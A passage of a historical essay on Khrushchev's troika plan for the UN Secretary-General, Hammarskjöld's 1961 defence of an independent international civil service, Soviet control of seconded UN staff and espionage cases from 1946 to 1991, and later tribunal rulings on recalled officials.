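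He argued the case more fully on 3 October, in a speech printed in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). Put in order, his reasoning ran as follows:

1. The Secretary-General interprets the decisions of the Assembly and the Council as well as carrying them out.
2. The three groups of states have different interests in how he does so, and each has its own code of ethics.
3. Nobody stands above the three groups, because there are no saints on earth.
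4. A single Secretary-General will therefore serve one group. In practice this is the West, which puts forward candidates acceptable to itself.
5. Each group should therefore have its own representative at the top.

Khrushchev's best argument was about trust rather than human nature. He admitted that the Western powers would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and said this would be understandable. By the same logic, the Soviet Union could not be expected to trust theirs. An office that acts for all states needs the trust of all of them, and a rival's distrust damages it even when the official has done nothing to deserve it. Khrushchev also pointed out that both sides were discussing an international armed force to follow disarmament, and argued that if the Secretary-General commanded it, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience.

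Khrushchev was less consistent about whether he objected to the office or to the man. On 24 September, in a conversation with President Nasser of Egypt published by the Wilson Center, he called Hammarskjöld far from the worst possible candidate. Nine days later he told the Assembly that Hammarskjöld had always been prejudiced against the socialist countries and ought to resign. In private guidance to the Soviet party's Central Committee after Lumumba's murder, *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1961), he objected to the office, arguing that under the existing structure anyone in the post would be a stooge of the colonial powers.

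*Soviet Plans For New U.N. Chief*, a newspaper report of March 1961, cited unnamed sources who said that Moscow would drop the whole plan if an African or Asian neutralist replaced Hammarskjöld. If the sources were right, the Soviet government thought that some individuals were neutral enough. But in April Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that while there were neutral countries, there were "no neutral men".

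### A veto inside the executive

Journalists and diplomats called the plan the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. It resembled the collegial principle that Germany and Italy had wanted for the League in 1930, but it added a veto. A news report of October 1961, *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, described a board of three men "each with a veto".

The permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions, but once the Council had sent troops to the Congo, the Soviet Union could not use its veto to stop Hammarskjöld from carrying out that decision. It also had no veto in the General Assembly, which had endorsed his handling of the Congo in September 1960. A veto inside the executive would have let each group block any flight, order or appointment, including those that carried out the Assembly's decisions. Lippmann concluded from his interview that Moscow would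 cooperate only if it had a veto "in the administration as well as in the policy-making", as quoted in The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), a New Zealand editorial.

Khrushchev answered the charge that three heads would paralyse the organisation by saying that their job would be to find decisions all three groups could accept. He argued that decisions serving only one group were unrealistic, because the West was no longer strong enough to impose them. This argument has some merit, since an operation that a great power resents can lose funding as well as support. But he also told the Assembly that with a different Secretariat and Security Council, UN troops would have thrown the colonialists out of the Congo, and a Western member of the troika could have vetoed that order.

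In the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union had agreed that a single impartial administrator should run the control system. On 21 March 1961 its negotiator asked instead for a council of three that could act only if all three agreed. The Soviet member could then have vetoed an on-site inspection of a suspicious tremor in Siberia. In a memorandum sent out in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, called the change "in effect, a nullification" of independent verification.

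Moscow defended the council in a memorandum that June, saying its purpose was to exclude the possibility that "any one side could gain an advantage" (quoted in the news report *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*). That is a reasonable aim for a negotiation, but an inspectorate is useful only if it can reach a finding that one side dislikes.

Frank Shanahan, formerly New Zealand's representative at the United Nations, made a different objection, reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Creation Of More Blocs*. He said that each of the three officials in Khrushchev's plan would answer first to his own country, which would create more blocs. Khrushchev could have replied that officials already served blocs and that he was merely acknowledging it. The dispute therefore still depended on his premise that no official can be neutral.

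### The Oxford lecture

Hammarskjöld agreed with Khrushchev that the office mattered more than its holder. He replied to Khrushchev in the Assembly that the issue was "not a question of a man but of an institution". But Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who worked with Hammarskjöld on his lecture of 30 May 1961, said the lecture was partly a personal defence and recalled that the Soviet attacks had affected him deeply.

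In the lecture, Hammarskjöld distinguished between two demands for "neutrality". He accepted that the Secretary-General had a basic duty to remain uninfluenced by national interests or ideologies, but said that requiring him to take no stand on political questions would conflict with the Charter.

Hammarskjöld also conceded much of what Khrushchev had said about people. An official need not be "a neuter", he said, and may have sympathies, antipathies and ideals, but must be aware of them and constantly check that they do not influence his actions. "Is not every judge professionally under the same obligation?" he asked. At a press conference two weeks later he went further, saying that there was "no neutral man" but that a person of integrity could still take neutral action. He thus rejected Khrushchev's assumption that a partial person must make partial decisions.

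Hammarskjöld had more trouble with vague instructions. Governments that disagree often settle on general wording and leave the Secretary-General to work out what it means. In 1956 the Security Council told him to arrange whatever measures he thought would reduce tension along the armistice lines in Palestine. In 1958 the Assembly asked him for "practical arrangements" that would help uphold the Charter's purposes in Lebanon and Jordan. The basic Congo mandate was one paragraph long and required him to give military assistance in consultation with the Congolese government. It offered little guidance once there were rival governments.

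Hammarskjöld repeatedly asked the Council what it wanted in the Congo, but often no majority agreed on an answer. Some people argued that he should then do nothing, since any step would offend somebody. He thought doing nothing was a tempting way to avoid criticism but a breach of duty, because a resolution remains in force until the body that passed it withdraws it. If a Secretary-General stopped work whenever a minority objected, that minority could undo a vote it had lost.

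Hammarskjöld's solution was to leave as little as possible to personal judgment. The Secretary-General should look first to the decisions of the main organs and to what members had said about them, then to the principles of the Charter and to general rules of law. He should report as fully as he could and ask for guidance whenever he was likely to get it. He could also consult governments privately through their permanent missions in New York.

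Hammarskjöld had advisory committees for the Congo and for the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956. Their members represented the governments most directly concerned and held diverse political views. The committees met part of Khrushchev's demand, since rival governments could tell the Secretary-General what they thought of his plans, though they could not veto them.

Hammarskjöld admitted that these methods would not remove all discretion, and that officials would still be accused of bias in using what remained. He said that neutrality was ultimately a question of integrity. If respect for law and truth brought an official into conflict with some interest, he argued, the conflict was "a sign of his neutrality".

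### An "intergovernmental" secretariat

The troika would have changed only the top of the Secretariat. In the lecture Hammarskjöld also opposed a plan for the staff below, under which most officials would be seconded from their governments on fixed-term contracts. He called the result an "intergovernmental" secretariat, because its members would be national officials on assignment. The governments behind the plan were reluctant to release people for long periods and tended to see an international official as a representative of his country and its ideology. Hammarskjöld thought this ran "squarely against" Articles 100 and 101.

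Some Western critics also proposed that governments lend staff to the Secretariat, but for a different reason. They argued that the Secretariat was becoming more internationalist while member states were becoming less so, and that the widening gap added to the world's tensions. They thought staff on loan would not work towards an internationalism that their governments disliked. Hammarskjöld replied that accepting this might prove "the Munich of international cooperation", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison is forceful, but it does not show that the critics were wrong to say the gap added to tensions.

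Hammarskjöld was willing to keep officials on secondment. He thought they did valuable work, especially on tasks that needed a diplomatic or technical background, though he would keep them away from assignments where their nationality might embarrass them or the parties. He feared that if they made up a large proportion of the staff, "say, in excess of one-third", it would be hard for the Secretariat to function as a body with exclusively international responsibilities, particularly if the governments that controlled these officials' futures did not accept the principle of independence.

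Hammarskjöld gave no calculation for the one-third limit, and his use of "say" suggests it was a rough estimate. He applied it to "short-term officials" and in the next sentence wrote of staff "in the seconded category", as if the two groups were the same. Many people on fixed terms have no ministry to return to, so counting fixed-term contracts would overstate the danger. The share of staff whose next job depends on their government is a more useful figure.

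### Testing the comparison with judges

Hammarskjöld held that an official has done his duty if he "knows himself to be free" from personal influences, but only the official can apply that test, and a biased one may sincerely believe he passes. Conflict with governments is also weak evidence of neutrality, since partisans get into conflicts too.

Hans Corell, the United Nations Legal Counsel from 1994 to 2004, later defended the lecture in *The Need for the Rule of Law in International Affairs* (2009). He argued that a Secretary-General who does the job properly will inevitably quarrel with member states at times, especially the major powers, and suggested that they treat such a quarrel as a possible "sign of health". A single quarrel cannot show that an official is neutral, but quarrels with more than one side are some evidence of it. According to the United Nations' *U Thant*, both France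 and the Soviet Union fell out with Hammarskjöld and refused to pay for the Congo operation. This weakens the charge that he simply served the West but does not refute it, since the United States supported him.

Outsiders can examine actions more easily than motives. They can read the mandate and the Secretary-General's reports, and see whether he treated similar cases alike. Hammarskjöld therefore improved the argument when he shifted it from whether officials are neutral to whether their actions are. But he relied on conscience for the decisions on which the mandate and the law gave least guidance, which are the ones a suspicious government most wants to check. Corell adds, as a practical safeguard, that a Secretary-General needs critical advisers. In his own work, Corell most trusted the advisers who questioned his ideas and made him think again.

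The comparison with judges leaves out much of what makes people trust judges. Corell (2020), in *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*, writes that he recognised the duty immediately from his years as a judge in Sweden. He then sets out the rules for members of the International Court of Justice, who may not hold political or administrative office, take other professional work, or sit in a case they previously took part in. Outsiders can check whether a judge has obeyed these rules without knowing what the judge thinks.

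Hammarskjöld's comparison of officials to judges fits career officials fairly well, but it fits poorly when an official's home state controls their next job. An official on secondment is more like a judge who will go back to work for one of the litigants after the trial, as Hammarskjöld's own worries about secondment imply. The comparison also assumes that judges usually set nationality aside, which their voting records can test. Corell raises the old question of who supervises the supervisors, and answers that international judges must approach their office with "a humble mind". This is good advice, but like Hammarskjöld's appeal to integrity, it relies on the individual's character.

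Vague mandates also make neutrality difficult when two rivals both claim to be the government. Closing an airfield hurts the one who needs aircraft, and leaving it open helps him, so neither choice is neutral in its effects. Khrushchev judged the operation by its effects, and Lumumba had lost. Hammarskjöld judged a decision by the reasons for it, so an official could meet his standard even when one side lost. But a vague mandate allows many respectable reasons, so the loser cannot easily tell whether the official acted on principle or preference. An official can still act neutrally under such a mandate, but it is much harder to show that he has. The governments that write the mandate can do more about this than the official can.

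### The end of the troika

In June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that the troika was a basic Soviet position and "not negotiable". By then, according to Time's *The Three Horses*, Soviet delegates had raised the idea in the talks on Laos and on nuclear tests, but few neutral states had come to support it. This seriously weakened a plan that claimed to give those states a third of the power.

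Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September, on a mission to mediate in the Congo. A week later Kennedy spoke against the troika in the General Assembly, saying that even its three horses "did not have three drivers" (Miller Center text). The Soviet Union kept proposing versions of the plan for a time. U Thant, Burma's representative at the United Nations, attacked the idea as a device to weaken the organisation.

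By October Moscow had conceded the main point. It proposed that the Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, invite one man to head the Secretariat temporarily, and denied that he would be subject to a veto. The remaining dispute was over his assistants. Time reported that the Soviet Union wanted three, whom he would have to consult on every issue, while the United States would accept five, whom he would not have to consult. The magazine called compulsory consultation "a vestigial veto". That slightly overstates its effect, since a Secretary-General could still disagree with the assistants he consulted, though an assistant could have caused delays by refusing to meet.

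U Thant became sole head of the Secretariat in November 1961. He was an Asian from a neutral country, much the kind of successor Moscow would accept, according to the March report. The Soviet government may have concluded that a neutral man could exist after all, or merely that it lacked the votes for three heads. The settlement did not change the contracts of the staff below him, and the Soviet Union continued to send its nationals to the Secretariat on loan.

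## Soviet staff on loan and the intelligence officers among them, 1946–1991

After the troika plan failed, Soviet nationals continued to join the Secretariat on secondment in growing numbers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) gives the fullest public description of how Moscow managed them. American intelligence agencies prepared the report for the committee, and it is hostile, but readers can compare parts of it with staff lists, court records and the Soviet government's own letters.

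Before 1954, the Soviet government sent only a few well-screened officials to the Secretariat. It regarded the United Nations as pro-American and feared that Soviet citizens would defect if they became international civil servants. Khrushchev changed the policy in 1955, when he realised that newly independent states would soon transform the UN's membership. The first people to fill the new posts were often poorly qualified. By 1984 the UN system employed about 1,000 Soviet and East European citizens, ten times as many as in 1959, according to the CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984). The CIA took its staffing data from the organisations' own published lists.

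### Approval in Moscow and supervision abroad

Soviet ministries nominated citizens for United Nations posts; individuals did not apply themselves. The Senate committee's report describes how the Foreign Ministry told other ministries about coming vacancies and gathered their nominations. The KGB, the state security and foreign intelligence service, investigated each nominee. The Central Committee of the Communist Party then had to approve every candidate. The nomination for Under-Secretary-General, the highest UN post that a Soviet citizen held, went to the Politburo, the party's ruling body.

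The KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, also nominated their own officers, and the KGB invented suitable careers for them. Applications went through the UN information office in Moscow, which the KGB staffed and controlled. Family connections mattered too. In 1983 three children of senior Foreign Ministry officials worked in the New York Secretariat, which suggests that some posts were given more as perks than as part of a plan.

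Arkady Shevchenko was the most senior Soviet official at the United Nations from 1973 until he defected in 1978. In his memoir, he wrote that each Soviet candidate for a UN job had to promise to use it in the Soviet interest, and that anyone who then took the UN oath "must commit perjury". *Spying at the U.N.* (Sciolino, 1985), a New York Times article, discusses the memoir.

A new Soviet official reported to a superior at the Soviet mission, the diplomatic office at the United Nations, before starting the UN job. The mission gave him instructions and evaluated his work for Moscow. He also belonged to a party group, whose secretary told him of the Central Committee's decisions and made sure he used his post for the Committee's current campaigns. The mission's security officer, from the KGB, watched him with the help of informants in UN offices. Intelligence officers in the Secretariat had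 a separate chain of command that even their Soviet superiors at the United Nations knew little about.

Every Soviet official had to report each contact with a foreigner, including meetings that the job required. So officials avoided meeting Western friends in UN restaurants and coffee shops, where somebody might see them and they would have to write a report. Once a year, each official also assessed how valuable his UN post was to the Soviet operation, and the Foreign Ministry used these assessments to plan future placements.

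A UN manager could assign work to a seconded Soviet official, but the Soviet mission and ministries controlled his pay, his appraisal and his next job. When Hammarskjöld warned about seconded staff in 1961, he focused on their future careers, but the Soviet system also controlled its staff closely while they served.

### The salary rule

Each Soviet official handed his entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission. The clerk gave him back the standard pay of a mission employee of the same rank, plus 10 per cent. Officials who lived outside the Soviet compound also received a housing allowance, which was usually less than the rent. When officials left the United Nations, the mission took the money they had paid into the UN pension fund.

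According to the Senate committee's report, the rule arose from jealousy. In the early 1960s the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that recent graduates working in international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. He sat on the Central Committee, and his colleagues there supported him.

The report estimates that the Soviet Union gained 20 million dollars a year in hard currency from these deductions, but does not explain how the analysts reached that total. The total comes to about 26,000 dollars for each Soviet official. The report adds that other member states' contributions covered 90 per cent of the salaries. Those states were therefore helping to pay for the mission that gave the officials their orders.

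At least three Western governments, including West Germany and Japan, supplemented the UN salaries of employees they had lent, although a staff rule forbade outside pay. They argued that people would otherwise lose money by moving to New York. The United States made up any loss when its employees returned to government service. Sciolino found no evidence that officials who received these supplements went on serving their governments, though many in the Secretariat thought the practice set a bad precedent. The Soviet rule gave a government much more power over its nationals, because the mission decided how much of their UN salaries they could keep.

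### How Moscow kept its posts

Secondment was common and lawful, and in 1984 more than 70 countries had civil servants on loan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union was unusual in relying on it almost completely. Bernstein (1984), in *U.N. Chief Rejects Soviet Defector's Job Plea*, reported that all Soviet employees of the Secretariat were officially on secondment. In January 1984 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar refused to keep Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official who had defected.

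Hardly any Soviet nationals had the option of a UN career. In September 1985, 442 of the 446 on the staff had fixed-term contracts, compared with about 30 per cent of all staff, according to *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N.* (Lichenstein, 1986), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute. Among professional staff, the proportion was 39.7 per cent for Africans, 31.1 per cent for West Europeans and 19.5 per cent for Americans.

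Moscow could also use the rules on geographical distribution to keep a post when its holder left. In 1980 the General Assembly declared that no post should be "the exclusive preserve" of any state. But the same resolution allowed the Secretary-General to replace an official on a fixed-term contract with someone of the same nationality, if the home state relied mainly on such contracts and would otherwise lose representation. Lichenstein thought this exception was designed to protect Soviet posts. It also met a legitimate need of small states, which could seldom spare trained people for a whole career.

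The Soviet Union took full advantage of the exception by staying near the bottom of its quota. The quota was 175 to 237 professional posts, and in June 1985 it held 176. If two Soviet staff had left and not been replaced by Soviet nationals, the country would have been under-represented, so it had a good argument for filling each vacancy with another Soviet national.

Western governments had accepted at least one of these reserved posts from the start. According to Lie, the five great powers agreed in 1946 that a Soviet national would head the department serving the Security Council, and one almost always did for the next four decades.

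### Influence, recruitment and technology

The Senate committee's report counts 773 Soviet nationals in the UN system in 1984. Of these, 469 worked for the United Nations itself, 69 for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, 59 for UNESCO and 51 for the WHO. By the report's estimate, about a quarter of the Soviet nationals in the Secretariat were KGB or GRU officers, and all the others had to help the KGB if it asked.

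Soviet officials influenced UN business mainly through the documents that staff prepare before governments meet. In 1983, for example, a Secretariat paper for a trade and development conference in Belgrade compared Soviet and Western aid so unfairly that the United States protested. Soviet officials also gave their delegation the interpreters' advance copies of speeches and inside information about the budget. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, the Soviet Under-Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate, and other delegates complained.

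In 1978, a dispute over a mock General Assembly for schoolchildren in Geneva showed how a Soviet official's duty to the UN could conflict with his loyalty to his government. A boy representing the United Arab Emirates moved to abolish the separate seats of Ukraine and Byelorussia, both part of the Soviet Union, and the children agreed. The next morning the Soviet ambassador demanded that the director of the UN building stop the event. The director explained that it committed the United Nations to nothing. But the children arrived to find the doors locked, because the Soviet official in charge of conference services had closed the building to them without consulting the director.

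Other examples are weaker. The report accuses a Soviet-run news digest of anti-American bias because, during the 1984 American election, it carried articles suggesting that President Reagan's arms control proposals were campaign politics. Those articles came from American newspapers, and an editor could have chosen them without orders from Moscow.

The CIA also doubted that the Soviet-led Security Council department achieved much. Citing academic work, it concluded that other members had "effectively neutralized" Soviet influence there by setting up separate staff to bypass the department. This limited the damage, but left the UN paying for a department that many of its members avoided.

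The United Nations gave Soviet intelligence officers access to foreign diplomats and to personal information that they could use to recruit agents. Long conversations with African and Asian diplomats attracted less suspicion in New York or Geneva than in those diplomats' own capitals. Soviet officials in the personnel offices could read staff files, which might reveal money troubles or grievances, and could help a useful person get a UN job. One of these officials, Gely Dneprovsky, ran personnel in Geneva from 1978 to 1983. Arne Treholt, a member of Norway's UN delegation, met his KGB contact in the UN library in New York. Norwegian prosecutors later accused him of passing NATO secrets to the Soviet Union.

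Officials collecting technology often began with open material. They used UN photocopiers and shipped boxes of technical literature home at the UN's expense. Unlike Soviet diplomats, they could travel freely in the United States, and their UN identification did not give their nationality. One GRU officer toured American research institutes posing as a German who worked for the United Nations on the law of the sea. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer working as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the American military at a librarians' conference. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for secret ones.

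The distribution of staff partly supports the claim that Moscow wanted technology. The CIA found no Soviet or East European nationals at the UN refugee agency, the Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Bank. But a nuclear power would want experts at the IAEA anyway, and the Senate committee's report acknowledges that the Soviet Union and the West shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

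### Gubitchev, Enger, Chernyayev and Zakharov

The first prominent espionage case involved Valentin Gubitchev, an engineer in the UN's headquarters planning office. On 4 March 1949 the FBI arrested him in New York with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee. Prosecutors charged him with trying to obtain defence documents through her. His lawyer said he had met her to express his "hot-blooded" love, according to Time's *Day of Judgment*.

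The Soviet embassy demanded Gubitchev's release and called him "a Soviet diplomat, an employee of the Secretariat" in a note attached to the State Department's *Soviet Protest of the Arrest of Gubitchev* (1949). It pointed out that he held the rank of third secretary and had entered the country on a diplomatic visa. In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), Judge Rifkind of the federal district court in New York rejected the claim to immunity. He held that Gubitchev, as a UN official, was "no one's emissary in any sense", and that the law protected UN staff only in their official work, which did not include espionage.

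Foy Kohler, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, thought that a UN employee could not keep diplomatic status without breaking his obligations to the organisation. In a telegram published as *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Kohler) to the Secretary of State* (1949), he suggested raising the matter at the United Nations. He also worried about his own staff, because a Soviet legal adviser had argued in print that Moscow could retaliate against American diplomats. He therefore hoped the court would deport Gubitchev rather than imprison him.

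In March 1950 the court gave Gubitchev a suspended 15-year sentence and ordered his deportation. The judge told him he had violated his UN oath, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Betrayed Cause of Peace* (1950). Gubitchev again claimed to be a diplomat and called the case "artificially manufactured".

The United Nations sometimes acted against such officials itself. In August 1956 Hammarskjöld dismissed Viktor Petrov, a Soviet translator, for activities beyond his official duties, according to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations (1956). The available evidence does not suggest that later Secretaries-General did this regularly. In its report, the Senate committee criticised the organisation for making no comprehensive effort to enforce its rules. It also said that Pérez de Cuéllar blocked some Soviet appointments but needed Soviet support for his diplomacy.

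In 1977 an American naval officer named Lindberg, who was working for the American authorities, took a cruise to Bermuda on a Soviet ship and passed one of its officers a note offering to sell information. Soviet agents then telephoned him with directions to places where he could leave documents and collect money, according to *Espionage* (1989), published by the US Navy's investigative service, NISCOM. On 20 May 1978 the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens at one of these places. One was a diplomat at the Soviet mission who had immunity, so the United States could only expel him. The others were Valdik Enger, a UN political affairs officer, and Rudolf Chernyayev, who worked in UN staff training. The indictment concerned a confidential navy report on anti-submarine warfare, among other material.

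The judge in *United States v. Enger* (1978) reproduced letters in which Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin claimed immunity for both men. Dobrynin wrote that the Soviet government had "made available the services" of each man to the United Nations, that each still held the diplomatic rank of second secretary, and that the Secretariat had known this throughout. The court refused immunity for much the same reasons as in 1949. The United Nations kept the men on special leave with full pay while the case continued.

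Dobrynin's letters are better evidence of the secondment system than most of the American accounts. The Soviet government wrote them for its own purposes and openly described two UN officials as diplomats it had lent. The letters contain no admission of spying or of giving instructions.

Moscow worked hard to recover the two men after their convictions. The White House (1979) announced on 27 April that President Carter had commuted their sentences and that the Soviet Union had released five prisoners. The Bukovsky Archive's *Political releases (April 1979)* (2024) reports that the Politburo had approved the decrees expelling those prisoners three days earlier, in line with a decision from the previous November.

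Gennadi Zakharov, a physicist, came to New York in late 1982 to work in the UN centre for science and technology. The following April he approached a student at Queens College, who reported him to the FBI and became its double agent. For two years Zakharov paid the student to take unclassified microfiche on computers, robotics and artificial intelligence from libraries. He also helped the student look for a job in high technology. The student joined a company that made parts for military aircraft engines, and in January 1986 Zakharov asked him to copy pages from its manuals. That August the FBI arrested Zakharov on a subway platform after he received three classified documents.

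The New York Times' *Behind Spy Arrest of Russian* (1986) describes an unwritten rule that Zakharov had broken. Soviet staff without diplomatic immunity usually identified possible sources and left collecting the secrets to diplomats, who had immunity. American officials said they wanted to confront Moscow over its use of the United Nations and considered Zakharov too minor to recruit.

A week after Zakharov's arrest, the Soviet authorities arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, and accused him of espionage. The two governments released both men within a month. Zakharov pleaded no contest, which allowed the court to sentence him without an admission of guilt, and left the United States on 30 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Impasse Ends*, he told reporters, "I am not a spy."

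The FBI controlled the source of the documents in both the 1978 and the 1986 cases. The cases show that Soviet UN employees would buy American secrets when offered them, but not how many real secrets they had obtained from others. In January 1987 the State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* listed 41 Soviet officials whom the United States had removed for espionage at the United Nations since 1950, 17 from the Secretariat and 24 from the Soviet mission. The list omitted cases that both governments had kept quiet.

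### Shevchenko's two governments

As Under-Secretary-General, Shevchenko often went to morning briefings at the Soviet mission, where he received explicit instructions about his UN work. One of his main duties was to find jobs for Soviet agents, according to U.S. News & World Report's *At United Nations, a Haven of Soviet Spies* (1985).

Shevchenko decided to defect in 1975. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, recalls in *Senator Moynihan's Spy Story* that Shevchenko first told an American in the Secretariat, and that the news reached the US mission. The Independent reported that the CIA required him to stay in his post and earn his asylum by spying. He did so until April 1978.

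A former American assistant secretary of state who had received some of Shevchenko's reports described them in the Los Angeles Times' *'Breaking With Moscow' Is a Break for U.S. Understanding of the Soviets*. The reports mentioned Soviet worries that Andrew Young, a later American ambassador, was winning friends among developing countries. Shevchenko's book reveals no major coup from his work for the CIA, according to the same newspaper's *Book Tells How Ex-Gromyko Aide Helped Break Secret Codes*.

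In 1978, Moscow called Shevchenko home less than two months after he had signed a new two-year UN contract, Teltsch (1978) reported in *Clues Are Offered Shevchenko Riddle*. He refused to go, citing "differences" with his government. The Soviet mission alleged that American intelligence agencies had arranged the affair as a provocation. American intelligence was involved, but the charge left out Shevchenko's own wish to defect.

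The New York Review of Books remarked that Shevchenko had lived "at least three kinds of a lie", beginning with the one Moscow required him to tell the United Nations. The CIA made his position there worse by having him work for it secretly for two and a half years while he was an Under-Secretary-General, although the United States had promised in Article 100 not to influence the staff. Article 100 makes no exception for officials who are already under another government's orders. Washington could have argued that Shevchenko was such an official and that he volunteered, which may reduce the harm to the organisation.

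### How many were intelligence officers

The Senate committee's figure of a quarter is the lowest of several estimates. *It's Time to Curb U.N.-Based Spies* (Geran, 1984) attributed to the FBI an estimate that about a third of Secretariat staff from the Soviet bloc spied on the United States. U.S. News & World Report reported that the FBI believed 500 of about 1,500 people from communist states at the United Nations were full-time spies. Lichenstein estimated that 35 to 50 per cent of Soviet-bloc staff were intelligence agents. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Steps for Halting U.N.-Based Spying Against the United States* (1986) raised the FBI's figure to "at least one-third and probably over one-half", for a group that included diplomats at the missions.

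Some of these estimates cover only Soviet nationals and others the whole bloc, and some include diplomats who never worked for the Secretariat. They also differ in whether they count only career intelligence officers or anyone who carried out an intelligence task. According to The Cipher Brief, Shevchenko said that half the Soviet nationals at the UN offices in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had explicit intelligence tasks. His estimate is compatible with the Senate committee's, because a quarter could have been career officers and another quarter could have had tasks.

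The estimates are also not independent, since at least three came from the FBI, which had some reason to estimate high because it needed people and money to watch the suspects. Defectors are a selected group who had rejected the Soviet system and depended on the governments that took them in. Shevchenko also had a book to sell, but few outsiders could have known as much about Soviet staff as he did. The Swiss government separately estimated in 1980 that at least 200 of some 650 Soviet officials in Switzerland were engaged in espionage. This estimate also covered people outside the United Nations, but it makes a figure of a quarter or a third seem reasonable.

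The evidence for government control of Soviet staff is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number of spies. Dobrynin's letters, the contract figures and the United Nations' own description of Soviet staff as on secondment all point to government control. The details of the salary rule depend more heavily on intelligence reports. When Sciolino asked the Soviet mission about Shevchenko's book, a diplomat there declined to comment.

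Western governments probably used UN staff for intelligence too. The Cipher Brief, in an opinion article based on a declassified British file, says they "surely" did but adds that documents are hard to find. A Western ambassador told Sciolino that it was "perfectly natural" for officials to tell their own missions what was happening at the United Nations. Such conversations could be anything from gossip to a breach of the oath. Apart from Shevchenko's case, there is little public evidence for comparing the two sides, and none of a Western equivalent to the Soviet system of approval and supervision.

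Brian Urquhart, a British Under-Secretary-General with 39 years at the United Nations, warned against judging the whole international civil service by the Soviet example. He told Sciolino that it worked "to a surprisingly large extent". He had an interest in defending the service, but most of its staff were not on loan from governments, and only a small share were Soviet nationals.

### Travel limits and cuts to the Soviet mission

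The United States had usually responded to UN espionage by quietly removing the spies. About ten left each year, according to U.S. News & World Report, and a replacement was often on the way within days. In 1985 and 1986 Washington tried to restrict what Soviet staff could do and how many officials the Soviet mission could have.

Congress passed the Roth-Hyde Amendment, which extended the travel restrictions on Soviet and some other diplomats to their fellow nationals in the Secretariat. *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* (Dewey 1986), another Heritage Foundation paper, supported the law but found large gaps in it. Polish, Bulgarian, Czechoslovak and East German officials had to book travel more than 25 miles from New York City through the State Department, unless they drove and stayed with friends. Hungarians and Romanians faced no restrictions. Soviet officials had to give only 48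 hours' notice, and the government usually approved the trip. American officials admitted privately that some people probably ignored the rules.

The limits made it harder for Soviet intelligence officers to use UN employment as cover for travel. But because the limits depended on nationality, a Soviet translator who had never spied could not travel as freely as a French colleague. This weakened the principle in Article 100, even if Moscow had done much more to undermine it.

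On 7 March 1986 the United States ordered the Soviet Union to reduce its UN mission from 275 people to 170 over two years. In September, while Zakharov's case was still unsettled, Washington ordered 25 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations to leave, and they left in October. On 19 October Moscow expelled five American diplomats. Two days later Washington expelled five Soviet officials from the embassy and the San Francisco consulate and ordered another 50 to leave, so that the two countries' diplomatic staffs would be equal in size.

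Reducing the mission, unlike expelling individuals, prevented Moscow from sending replacements, because the positions no longer existed. It may also have hampered intelligence officers in the Secretariat, who depended on the mission for instructions and for colleagues with immunity. The Cipher Brief cites a precedent from 1971, when Britain expelled 105 Soviet officials. Oleg Kalugin, a former senior KGB officer, later said that Soviet intelligence there never recovered.

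Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence for New York, so it is unclear how much espionage the cuts prevented. The cuts did not end espionage there. The Cipher Brief reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service continued the KGB's work at the United Nations after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and that one of its officers defected from the Russian mission at the end of that decade.

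The American travel limits and the smaller mission also did not restrict secondment. Moscow could still choose its nationals in the Secretariat, take their salaries and call them home. Lichenstein wanted to limit secondment to half of a large country's nationals in professional UN posts, and to cut American funding if the organisation allowed more.

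## Court rulings on staff whose governments turned against them, 1974–1992

The Soviet system of secondment worked only if the United Nations let officials go when Moscow recalled them. An official who did not want to leave could ask an administrative tribunal to rule on whether the UN was legally required to let Moscow recall him. The Americans whom Lie dismissed had taken their own cases to a tribunal in 1953.

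These disputes usually arose at the end of a fixed-term contract. Under the staff rules, such contracts carried no expectation of renewal, so an organisation could end an official's employment by letting the contract expire. The tribunals had to decide whether a home state's objection was a lawful reason for doing so.

### Levcik and Rosescu

The UN Administrative Tribunal had already defined secondment in 1964, in a case that an official named Higgins brought against the UN's maritime organisation. According to Knox (1991) in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, the definition requires a specified period, defined terms and a right to return to government service. The tribunal also held that the organisations concerned could not change those terms at their sole discretion, according to the yearbook summary in *Chapter V. Decisions of administrative tribunals of the United Nations*.

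In 1974 the tribunal considered a case in which there was no secondment agreement. The Secretary-General had declined to renew the fixed-term contract of Levcik, a Czechoslovak national, after his government objected. The tribunal held that, without such an agreement, the Secretary-General could not rely on a government's decision to justify his own decision about a member of staff.

The judgment in Levcik depended on whether a secondment agreement existed. The ILO's tribunal, which also hears cases from other agencies, took a broader approach in 1980 in *Rosescu v. IAEA*. Romania had opposed a further contract for Rosescu, one of its nationals at the atomic energy agency in Vienna, and the Director General let him go. The tribunal ruled against the agency. It reasoned that an executive head may consult a government about one of its nationals, but must put the organisation's interests first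 and may not give up a decision merely to please a member state.

### How Yakimetz lost his post

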